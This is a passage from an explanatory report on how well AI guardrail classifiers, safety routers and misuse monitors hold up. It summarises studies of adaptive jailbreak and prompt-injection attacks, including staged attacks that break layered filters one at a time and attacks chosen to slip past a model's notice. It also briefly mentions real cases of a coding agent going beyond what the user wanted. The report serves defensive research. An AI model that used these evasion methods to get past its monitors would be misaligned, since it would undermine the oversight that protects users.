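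Majhi and colleagues then replaced the fixed margin with a learned rule for when to escalate to the better classifier. The rule used the first score and five simple features of the text, and they chose its threshold to reward accuracy and penalise escalation. They measured the results by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

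| Prompts | First stage alone | Fixed margin | Learned rule | Escalated by the learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.1% |
| Disguised | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.4% |

The learned rule was slightly more accurate than the fixed margin on ordinary prompts, but did worse than the first stage alone on disguised versions of the same prompts. It had learned from ordinary text that a confident first stage is usually right, so it was least likely to send prompts to the second stage when they most needed it.

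The absolute scores on disguised text need some caution, because a first stage of the same type scored 0.95 in the paper's main tests. The comparison between the rules is more reliable, since all of them used the same two classifiers. Widening the fixed margin from 0.05 to 0.35 raised the score on disguised text from 0.35 to 0.65, but it also raised the share of prompts escalated from 4% to 34%. An operator can make this kind of gate safer by escalating more prompts, but that gives up most of the savings the gate was meant to provide.

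### How much a safety router can gain

Some routers are meant to improve safety by sending each request to the model that will handle it most safely. Researchers usually evaluate such a router by comparing it with the best single model in the pool. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) examines how they choose that model. If they choose it using the test results, they give it an advantage that no operator could have, because an operator has to choose a model before the requests arrive.

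The size of this error is

(harm from the model chosen on training data) − (harm from the model chosen on test data)

which can't be negative. Bhatti and Vaddina measured it mainly on HELM Safety, with 44 models and 393 requests, and on AgentDojo. They first split the requests at random, and then kept whole categories of requests or whole environments out of the training data, as a stand-in for attacks of an unfamiliar kind.

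| Split | Error on HELM Safety | Error on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.3 to 3.0 points | 0.3 to 0.4 points |
| Whole groups held out | 4.5 to 11.3 points | 2.7 to 2.8 points |

Comparing a router with the best model chosen in hindsight can make a useful router look useless. With all 44 models and unfamiliar categories, the router's harm rate was 8.2%, while the best model in hindsight had a rate of 0%. The model an operator would actually have chosen had a rate of 11.3%, about 3 points higher than the router's.

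Even so, the router did little to produce that result. On unfamiliar categories, it usually chose one model for every request, and in 82% to 91% of cases this was the model the operator would have picked anyway. On a common measure of how well a score separates harmful from harmless outcomes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its predictions fell from 0.86 with random splits to 0.65 with unfamiliar categories. When the new requests resembled the old ones, the router beat even the model chosen with hindsight.

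The size of the error depends a good deal on the data. Three of seven safety datasets met the test that Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance, and using a different automated judge cut the 11.3 points to 1.2. Still, an attacker can choose an unfamiliar kind of request, so the results with held-out categories are more relevant to security.

Timing is also a problem for agents, because a router usually chooses a model when the user's request arrives, and a prompt injection may only appear later, in an email or web page that the agent opens. Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that on AgentDojo, a perfect router that had to choose before the agent started work would reduce harm by at most two percentage points compared with a sensible fixed choice of model. This is partly because one model in the pool already had almost no failures. They say AgentDojo can't show how much a router would help if the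 models had different weaknesses.

### Relying on the model to notice

If the router has to choose too early, an operator could instead wait for the model to notice an injection and act on its warning. Bhatti and Vaddina tested this idea on published records of attacks planted in material that agents load while they work. It looks very promising at first. When the agent remarked on the planted instructions, harm followed in 0.4% of cases, compared with 63% when it didn't. (A single automated judge decided both whether the agent had noticed and whether harm had followed, so the gap may be partly the judge's doing.)

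They then simulated an attacker who knows which model is running and chooses, from a handful of published attack templates, the one that model is least likely to notice. They picked the template using half of the runs and measured its effect on the other half. The share of attacks that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recognised fell from 22.6% to 3.0%, and a separate check based on a fixed word list showed the same drop. The other models' rates did not fall, but they were already as low as they could go. Because this attacker only picked from existing templates, someone who wrote new ones could probably do at least as well.

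A lower recognition rate doesn't always mean more harm. Bhatti and Vaddina used the records to estimate how much harm would result if a system handed the task to a fallback model whenever the first model raised no alarm. The attacker's choice reduced harm by 5 to 11 points, because one of the possible fallback models resisted nearly all of the templates. Without that model in the pool, the same choice increased harm by 2 to 9 points. An operator who measured only how often the first model noticed attacks couldn't have told whether harm had gone up or down.

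The records also include agents working under four policies, which respectively require the user's confirmation, forbid network access, add a code audit, and have the agent review its plan a second time. No attack succeeded in the 130 episodes recorded under each policy. This looks like evidence for controlling actions instead of relying on the model's judgement.

Bhatti and Vaddina warn against reading it that way. The published release contains no software that enforced the policies, and no episode shows an action being mechanically blocked. But the agent used the language of the policy in 86 of the 520 episodes with a policy, and in none of the 1,342 without one. The agents may have read the policy, become suspicious and declined. If so, the zeros depend on the same recognition that the attacker could weaken in GPT-5.4.

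The zeros are also weaker than they look. Only 10 episodes allow a fair comparison with an undefended run on the same model and attack. With no successes in 10 tries, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is

1 − 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 31%

Bhatti and Vaddina recommend enforcing such policies in software outside the model, as CaMeL does, and then measuring harm against an attacker who chooses what the model sees. They haven't tested that design.

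## How well do guardrail classifiers hold up against attackers who adapt?

Developers often test a guardrail classifier on a fixed collection of known attacks. Classifiers usually do worse in tests with adaptive attacks, though how much worse depends on the classifier and on what the attacker needs to get past it.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

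They used four families of attack:

- gradient-based attacks, which use a model's internals to calculate which changes to a text would help
- reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding the ones that work
- search, in which a language model keeps varying the most promising attacks so far
- people, in an online competition with more than 500 participants

Some of the defences worked by adding instructions to the prompt, some by training the model on known attacks, and some by running a hidden test that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. Four were filters, separate classifiers that check text for planted instructions. These are the results of the search attack against the filters:

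| Filter | What it is | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI Detector | A small fine-tuned language model | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | A small fine-tuned language model | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | A Google product whose design isn't public | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A small fine-tuned language model | 71% |

The competition also produced 123 successful injections against the filters' strictest setting.

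Many of the texts that got through didn't look harmful or show a clear intention to override the user. A filter strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of ordinary text, and the filters already had more false alarms than the other defences. The scores of harmful and ordinary texts again overlap, and here the attacker deliberately looks for texts in that overlap.

The search attack received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which many real attackers would not. Nasr and colleagues also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Their results therefore give little indication of how many hours or dollars an attack would take. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a "useful—but limited" part of a defence, since filters are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers.

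MELON, another of the defences, relies on a hidden test, but secrecy helped it only a little. The search attack succeeded against it 76% of the time with no knowledge of how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, found one way that training can make a classifier easier to evade. He had a general-purpose Llama model and a version fine-tuned for security work judge whether scripts were malicious. The fine-tuned model did better on ordinary scripts, but it missed some malicious scripts after he rewrote them without changing what they did. The general model caught all of the same rewritten scripts, so a developer who compared the two only on ordinary scripts would have picked the one that was easier to fool. Fine-tuning had apparently taught that model to rely on particular words that usually appear in malicious code.

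### What attackers learn from a refusal

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes a test in which one language model attacked another over several rounds. The defending models were general-purpose, so the results don't give miss rates for guardrail classifiers. They do help separate two advantages of an adaptive attacker, getting more tries and learning from the failed ones.

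The benchmark has 21 scenarios. In one, the defender audits vendors and the attacker tries to get a particular vendor a passing score. In another, the defender protects a password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. Only the attacker could see what had happened in earlier rounds.

| Defender | Attacks that succeeded in round one | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
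|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

(The version that Jain and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML gave slightly higher figures for the full contests, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

These numbers alone don't show that the attackers learned anything. A 1% chance per round gives about a 14% chance over 15 independent rounds, which is close to the result for Gemini. The zeros for the other two models, from 315 contests each, are compatible with a true rate of almost 1%.

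A separate experiment on three scenarios gives better evidence of whether attackers succeed by learning or just by trying many times. Attackers that had 15 attempts and could see their earlier ones, along with the defender's replies, won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers that had 15 attempts but no memory of earlier ones won none. So in these scenarios, nearly all of the danger came from learning, which the formula for repeated independent tries leaves out.

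Memory also helped the defender. Letting it remember the earlier rounds cut the success rate from 57% to 31%, with the attacker's instructions unchanged. A filter that reads a whole conversation has some of this advantage, but loses it when the attacker starts a new conversation.

Jain and colleagues then replayed attacks that had worked. The same text worked again 67% of the time on the same model and 12% on a different model. An attacker who shares successful wording therefore gives other people a good chance of success against the same model.

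### The best results for the defence

The strongest evidence in favour of guardrail classifiers comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*. The company writes a list of rules, called a constitution, describing permitted and forbidden content. A language model uses the rules to generate training examples, and further steps translate and paraphrase them and add known jailbreak styles. In the original design, one classifier checks the prompt, and another scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

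Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people made a serious attempt, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

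That result was impressive, but the classifiers in that test also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unprotected model and needed 23.7% more computation. In automated tests with jailbreaks about chemical weapons, it cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%. The thousands of hours of human testing, however, were done on the earlier system, not on the version with the low false alarm rate.

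In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demo. According to an unofficial summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, the demo held out for five days against 339 participants, who had more than 300,000 interactions with it. Four people eventually got through all eight levels, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. The old system judged answers without seeing the prompt, and attackers had found ways to make an answer look harmless on its own. The new classifiers read the prompt and the answer together. To save computing power, the final design has two stages, like Fable 5's cybersecurity check. A probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

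The researchers had bounty hunters attack four designs. They counted a *high-risk vulnerability* whenever an attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| Design | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
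| Prompt and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| The same in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final design. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

There is strong evidence that the final design uses much less computing power and has a low refusal rate, but much weaker evidence that it is harder to break. If it were exactly as easy to break as the old design, we would expect 198,000 queries to reveal about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats the discoveries as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The bounty rules and the questions also changed between some of the tests.

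These figures show that breaking the classifiers took skilled people a lot of work, which *The Attacker Moves Second* doesn't show for the filters it tested. Like the bounty results for Fable 5, the figures aren't miss rates.

A successful attack could also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions under two attacks that had worked on the old design. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. In the risk formula, the disguise lowered p, the chance of harm after a miss. The difference between the two scores suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces the model's performance less.

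These classifiers probably did so much better than the four filters partly because Anthropic built them from much larger models and trained them on a narrower subject. The attackers also had a harder goal. Someone planting an instruction in an email needs the agent to obey it once, but the bounty hunters needed detailed answers to a series of questions. They also didn't receive a confidence score after every attempt.

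### Automated attackers catch up

In 2025, human red-teaming was a stronger test than Nasr and colleagues' search attack. On a subset of scenarios where they compared the two, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively broke every scenario.

Attackers have now got past at least some guardrail classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that outside experts, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without a probe. The UK AI Security Institute has since got past classifiers of this kind with an automated attack.

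In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported on an automated attacker that the company had built. Anthropic compared it with the best entries from bounty programmes on its biological weapons classifiers, using eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The automated attacker beat the bounty entries in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes had run for weeks or months.

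Anthropic hasn't yet published the details, and the comparison doesn't include success rates for either kind of attack. Still, it makes hours of human red-teaming a less useful measure of security, because a classifier that takes a skilled person 30 hours to break may take an attacker with a similar tool much less of their own time. In the roadmap, Anthropic promises to keep up the rigour of the safeguards but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

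### Two filters that each miss 1%

If a single classifier can't be made reliable enough, a developer can add another. Suppose that two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests, and a flag from either one blocks the request. If their misses are independent, both miss

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01% of harmful requests. This is a hundredfold improvement for the price of one more filter and up to twice as many false alarms.

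The multiplication works only if knowing that one filter missed a request tells you nothing about the other. In general, if both filters have a miss rate m and ρ is the correlation between their misses,

P(both miss) = m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

For a miss rate of 1%, this gives:

| Correlation (ρ) | Both filters miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the filters' misses makes the combined miss rate eleven times as high as it would be if the misses were independent. Filters trained on similar data will probably have correlated misses, because they tend to misclassify the same requests as harmless.

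Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the bounty hunters' prompts with and without classifiers. When the model relied only on its own training to refuse harmful requests, 14% of the attacks succeeded. A classifier on the prompt reduced this to 2%, and adding one on the answer reduced it to 0.5%. The second classifier was a real gain, but it still let through about a quarter of the attacks that got past the first, so expecting it to miss only a few percent of them would have been far too optimistic.

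Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two ordinary classifiers correlated more closely with each other than with those of a probe that reads the model's internal activity instead of the text. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. These results are a good reason to choose filters that work in different ways.

However, they measured this low correlation on a collection of old jailbreaks, and an adaptive attacker may still have little trouble finding text that gets past both. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined.

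### When a second stage adds misses

Some systems with two classifiers get no protection from the multiplication at all. In a two-stage design like Anthropic's, the second classifier sees only what the first one flags, and a request gets through if either of them passes it. With independent misses of 1% each, the system misses

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

of harmful requests, about twice as many as either classifier alone. The purpose of the second stage is to reduce false alarms and computing costs. Developers can compensate by making the first stage very sensitive, as Cunningham and colleagues did, because a false alarm there only sends the conversation on for a closer look.

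Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests and gradually stop paying attention to them. In auto mode, classifiers make many of these decisions instead. In testing, adding a second classifier stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

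This may be a sensible choice for a coding tool, since people turn off a safeguard that keeps interrupting them. But a reader who is told only that the system has "two layers" could easily assume that the second layer made misses rarer.

### Breaking the layers one at a time

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested whether layered classifiers hold up when an attacker targets each layer separately. One classifier checked the input to an open language model, Qwen3-14B, and another checked its output. Their best pipeline used the general-purpose model Gemma 2 as both classifiers, prompted with instructions and a few examples, and it did better than models that other developers had trained specifically for the job.

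The researchers set every pipeline to refuse 15% of harmless queries. This favours the defence, since that rate would be far too high for most products. They then attacked the best pipeline using ClearHarm, a set of requests with no plausible legitimate purpose.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Success |
|---|---|---|
| An existing jailbreak method, with 40 attempts per request | Nothing about the pipeline | 0% |
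| An attack built in stages, one for each component | Which component blocked each attempt | 71% |
| A staged attack built on a different pipeline and then transferred | Little about the target | 33% |

A developer who had stopped after the 0% result would have concluded that the layers worked.

Feedback about which component blocked an attempt is so useful because it lets the attacker work on each filter separately. For example, an attack might need one trick for each of two filters, and each trick the attacker tries might have a 1% chance of working. If the attacker can tell which filter blocked an attempt, finding both tricks takes about 100 + 100 = 200 tries on average. If the attacker learns only that the attack failed, both tricks have to work at once, which takes about 100 × 100 = 10,000 tries.

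The 71% comes from the best of four finished attacks. Developing them took 507 hours on a high-end graphics processor, or roughly $1,500 at a rental price of $3 an hour. The transferred attack took 15 hours.

The 33% figure calls for more caution. To save time, McKenzie and colleagues chose which attacks to transfer by testing them on the target's individual components, which a complete outsider couldn't do. They also say that this attack wouldn't work on classifiers that read the answer while the model writes it, such as Anthropic's. However, they found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking each system's components separately.

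Their main advice to developers is to make every refusal look the same, whichever component produced it. They also recommend making refusals take the same time, so that an attacker can't use the delay to tell how far a request got. These changes would block the staged attack that reached 71%, but not the transferred one. To make transfer harder, they suggest training filters on private data and not releasing closely related models to the public. Identical-looking refusals have a similar drawback to Fable 5's hidden safeguard, since legitimate users can't tell when a filter has stopped them by mistake.

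### Limits, bans and later review

An attacker who needs many tries is vulnerable to defences, such as account bans, that don't depend on judging every request correctly. Suppose each try has a 0.1% chance of getting past the classifier, and the provider bans an account after ten flagged requests. Each account then has about a 1% chance of success before the ban, so an attacker needs around 100 accounts on average. Whether that is a serious obstacle depends on how hard it is to open an account, so bans work much better for a provider that requires proof of identity than for one that asks only for an email address.

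Bans and rate limits are most useful against attacks that adapt to the live system. Going by the settings in the STACK study, the staged attack would need hundreds of thousands of queries, which a provider should notice. The transferred attack needs only about 40 queries to the target for each request, because the attacker does the rest of the work away from the target. Once someone has found wording that reliably gets through, the live classifier no longer produces flags to count toward a ban or rate limit.

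Providers can also review conversations afterward. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

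On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Its true miss rate may differ from 22%, because the stronger classifier also makes mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier correctly flags 800 of them. Self-assessment then catches 624 of those 800 and could catch anywhere from none to all of the other 200, so its true miss rate would be between 18% and 38%. Zhang, Xia and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified.

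Self-assessment does much worse as a live filter. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), using it to block requests immediately reduced the attack success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which wording triggered it and try again. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background. The system groups the flags by organisation each day and sends accounts with several serious flags to the safety team.

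Grouping conversations by account also helps with false alarms. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless conversations produce 10,000 flags, far too many for people to read. But suppose reviewers look only at accounts with at least three flags in 20 conversations. If false alarms are independent, an innocent account has about a 0.1% chance of reaching three flags. An account whose 20 conversations are all harmful, each with a 78% chance of a flag, is almost certain to reach three. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, since a virologist's conversations may all look suspicious for the same reason, but reviewers can recognize this by looking at the whole account.

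There is some evidence that later review finds serious misuse. Phoenix reports that self-assessment led Anthropic to a single customer responsible for more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company's investigators identified and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts at hacking, fraud and the misuse of biology. The company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Such a report can't show how many operations went undetected.

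The main weakness of later review is that the user already has the answer. This matters a great deal if one detailed answer about a virus is enough to cause harm, but less for a fraud that takes months and thousands of messages, because the provider can still cut it off.

Later review also requires access to the conversations, and some business customers don't allow Anthropic to keep theirs. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system for these customers that entered public testing in November. It looks for misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

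Finally, a classifier can fail because of the software around it. During Sharma and colleagues' bounty programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug that let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that vetted them lacked adequate screening.

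## Can a classifier's own reliability be proved?

A classifier's measured miss rate applies only to the inputs it was tested on. A guarantee for other inputs requires a theorem, and every such theorem assumes something about where those inputs come from or how much they can differ from known ones. Developers can prove useful properties this way, but no theorem published so far seems to guarantee a low miss rate for a text classifier against an attacker who can write anything.

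### Counting clean tests

Suppose a classifier has a miss rate of m, and a tester gives it n harmful requests, each drawn independently. The chance that it catches all of them is (1 − m)^n. If a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance at some value of m, the tester can rule out that value with 95% confidence. The largest miss rate that remains possible is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Three thousand tests without a miss therefore support a miss rate of at most 0.1%, and getting to 0.01% takes 30,000. A single miss is costly. One miss in 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 0.16%, and the tester then needs about 4,700 tests in total, with no second miss, to get back to 0.1%.

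Outside testers can use the bound without knowing how the classifier works, but the tests have to be independent. A developer who writes 30 questions and paraphrases each one 100 times has closer to 30 independent tests than 3,000, so the valid bound may be nearer 10% than 0.1%.

The calculation is also invalid if a developer tests several classifiers and releases the one with the best result. A classifier that misses exactly 0.1% of harmful requests has about a 5% chance of catching all 3,000 in a test. If the developer tests 20 such classifiers, each on a separate set of 3,000 harmful requests, the chance that at least one catches them all is 64%.

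The system tested must also be the system that runs. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) used reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as safety classifiers. With a limit of 16 tokens, three of these models ran out of tokens and returned no valid score in 100 attempts each. Software that treats an empty reply as a default score would continue without reporting an error.

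Finally, the bound requires the test requests and later requests to be exchangeable, and adaptive attacks violate that assumption. Adding jailbreaks to the test helps, but the bound then covers only jailbreaks drawn in the same way, not techniques invented later.

### Calibrating a threshold

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a classifier's threshold, and they bound the errors that follow even if the classifier's scores are poor. Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, apply one to a cost-saving router. The guarantee is

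Pr( Pr(Y = 0 | s(X) ≥ t*) > α ) ≤ δ

- X is a future query, and s(X) is the router's estimate of how likely the cheap model is to be good enough for it.
- t* is the chosen threshold. Queries that score at least t* go to the cheap model.
- Y = 0 means that this was a mistake, because the cheap model gets the answer wrong and the expensive one would have got it right.
- The inner probability is therefore the share of mistakes among the queries sent to the cheap model, and α is the largest share the operator will accept.
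- The outer probability is over the random draw of calibration examples. δ is the risk the operator accepts of drawing a misleadingly easy set.

Suppose α = 5% and δ = 10%, and that at a threshold of 0.9, 200 calibration queries would go to the cheap model, with 3 mistakes. The Clopper-Pearson formula, which extends the counting rule to any number of errors, gives an upper bound of 3.3%, so this threshold is acceptable. Suppose that at 0.8, 400 queries would go to the cheap model, with 16 mistakes. The observed rate is 4%, but the upper bound is 5.6%, so the operator has to reject this threshold and give up some of the savings.

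On school maths problems, that margin kept the mistake rate below the 30% that Uddin and Bauer allowed. Their router sent 37% of the test queries to the cheap model, with a mistake rate of 28.0%. A threshold tuned in the usual way, without the margin, sent 60% there, with a mistake rate of 31.7%. These figures come from a single split of the data.

The proof also needs slightly more than exchangeability, because the search tries many thresholds and each one is another chance to get a low mistake count by luck. Uddin and Bauer rely on the mistake rate falling steadily as the threshold rises, and they found that it did in at least 99.3% of steps. They mention a stricter search that doesn't need this condition.

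If a safety team borrowed the formula and let Y = 0 mean "this request is harmful", the inner probability would be the share of harmful requests among those the gate lets through, not the miss rate. If harmful requests are rare, that share is tiny even for a gate that lets everything through. To bound the miss rate, the team would have to calibrate on harmful requests alone.

Strict targets also require a much better gate. On a general-knowledge test, the cheap model was good enough for 78.4% of queries. To keep mistakes below 20% of the queries sent to that model, the router only had to be 1.1 times as likely to send it a suitable query as an unsuitable one. By the same formula, a 0.1% target would require the router to be about 275 times as likely.

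Exchangeability fails whenever the distribution of queries changes after calibration, and attackers can cause this deliberately. Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers only the average mistake rate over all queries sent to the cheap model. The rate on one subject can be well above α, and an attacker who finds that subject can keep sending queries about it.

### When the traffic changes

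Some methods do not assume exchangeability. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona et al., 2026) proves a bound for any sequence of inputs, even one chosen by an adversary, provided the whole sequence is fixed in advance. For each input, the system either outputs a set of plausible labels or requests the true label, for instance from a person. It gets no feedback on whether the sets it outputs are right. But it requests labels at random moments, so the labelled inputs are a fair sample of the stream, and the system can use them to estimate how well each possible threshold would have done.

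Over T inputs, the system buys labels for a share T^(−1/3) of them, and

expected coverage ≥ β − O(T^(−1/3))

Coverage is the share of inputs for which the system outputs a set that contains the true label. The operator chooses β, and the last term is a shortfall that shrinks as T grows. For a million inputs, the system obtains about 10,000 labels. With ten candidate thresholds, the shortfall is at most about four percentage points.

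Four percentage points is a large margin when the goal is to prove a miss rate of 0.1%. Coverage, like overall accuracy, is also a poor measure of the miss rate when harmful requests are rare. A prediction set that contains both "harmful" and "harmless" always counts as correct, but something else must then decide how to treat the request. An attacker who rewrites a request after each refusal also violates the assumption that the sequence of requests is fixed in advance.

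An operator could instead keep the original calibration and watch for signs that it no longer applies. Leong's monitor compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen sample of earlier ones. It computes

D = max over s of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s, and raises an alarm when D passes a threshold. Leong tried this with four classifiers and five kinds of shift, in 800 runs. In 86.8% of them, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and stayed quiet on a matching stream without one. With the smaller window, this took about 40 inputs on average. The false alarm rate on unchanged streams was between 2% and 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

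These runs switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so they show that the monitor detects a large change in scores, which is easier than detecting a rise in the miss rate. In a simulation where harmful prompts made up a constant share of the traffic, that share had to be about 20% for the monitor to detect it 80% of the time. The monitor would probably not detect one attacker among thousands of ordinary users.

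The monitor did worst when the attack fooled the classifier being monitored. Leong streamed 22 texts that had fooled a classifier called DeBERTa, and the monitor on its scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. This makes sense because a successful attack gives a harmful request the score of a harmless one. The same texts increased the scores of another classifier, Llama Guard, whose monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs.

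Theory is more useful for limiting false alarms than for limiting missed changes. Some monitors work like a gambler who starts with $1, repeatedly bets that the scores have changed, and raises an alarm on reaching $20. If nothing has changed and the bets are fair, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. This doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch a real change quickly, or at all. Leong also tested a monitor of this kind, but used an estimate from data where the theorem requires the exact value, so even the limit on false alarms didn't strictly apply.

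After an alarm, the operator still has to restore the lost coverage. Leong tried reweighting the old calibration data to resemble the new prompts. Llama Guard's coverage had fallen from 89% to 17.5% on paraphrased harmful prompts, and reweighting raised it by 1.5 points. The test was hard because all the calibration prompts were harmless. Reweighting helped DeBERTa much more, raising its coverage from 39.5% to 78.5%.

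### Certifying a region inside the classifier

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a specified set, so the proof doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. The difficulty with text is specifying the set, since nobody can write down all harmful requests. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, define it inside the classifier instead. Just before its final step, a classifier has turned the whole prompt into a list of numbers x. The final step computes

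f(x) = σ(w·x + b)

where w and b are learned weights and σ is a function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A larger sum always gives a larger score.

The researchers collect the lists for known harmful prompts and draw a box around them, with a lower and an upper limit for each number. To find the lowest score in the box, they take the lower limit wherever the weight is positive and the upper limit wherever it is negative. For example, suppose there are two numbers, the first between 1 and 3 with weight 2, and the second between 0 and 1 with weight −1. If b is zero, the lowest possible sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, every point in the box counts as harmful, so the box is certified.

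Three classifiers were trained, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and boxes were drawn using 10,000 toxic prompts. Verification failed for every classifier, both with a single box and with several smaller ones, because the classifier would pass at least one point inside a box as harmless.

Such a hole isn't necessarily an attack, because the point may not correspond to any text, and the researchers can't translate it back into a prompt. But when they ran the original toxic prompts through the classifiers, some scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold, so the classifiers do miss real prompts. A single box around all 10,000 prompts includes these misses, so its verification was bound to fail. An ordinary test on the same prompts would have found the problem.

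The Llama classifier had caught all 100 harmful prompts in a separate test. The counting rule would put its miss rate at about 3% at most, but the rule doesn't apply because the researchers had used the same prompts to choose the threshold.

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with a smooth statistical model of where harmful prompts fall, and calculated how much of the modelled harm each classifier would flag at two thresholds. One was an ordinary threshold, and the other was a cautious one, low enough to catch every harmful prompt in the 100-prompt test. The false alarm rates below follow from the accuracy they report for 100 harmless prompts.

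| Classifier | Modelled harm flagged, ordinary threshold | False alarms | Modelled harm flagged, cautious threshold | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 6% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 25% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 3% | 80% | 3% |

BERT's 100% looks like a strong certificate, but the classifier gets it by flagging more than half of the harmless prompts. (The two Llama thresholds are the same.)

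Even a certified box would miss some harmful texts. The single box for Llama contained only 23% of the harmful prompts that the researchers had held back, so a certificate would not have covered the other 77%. Verification also applies only to the final step, not to the much larger part of the network that turns text into numbers. If an attacker finds a wording that the network places outside the box, the certificate is still valid but doesn't cover that text.

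### Certifying small edits

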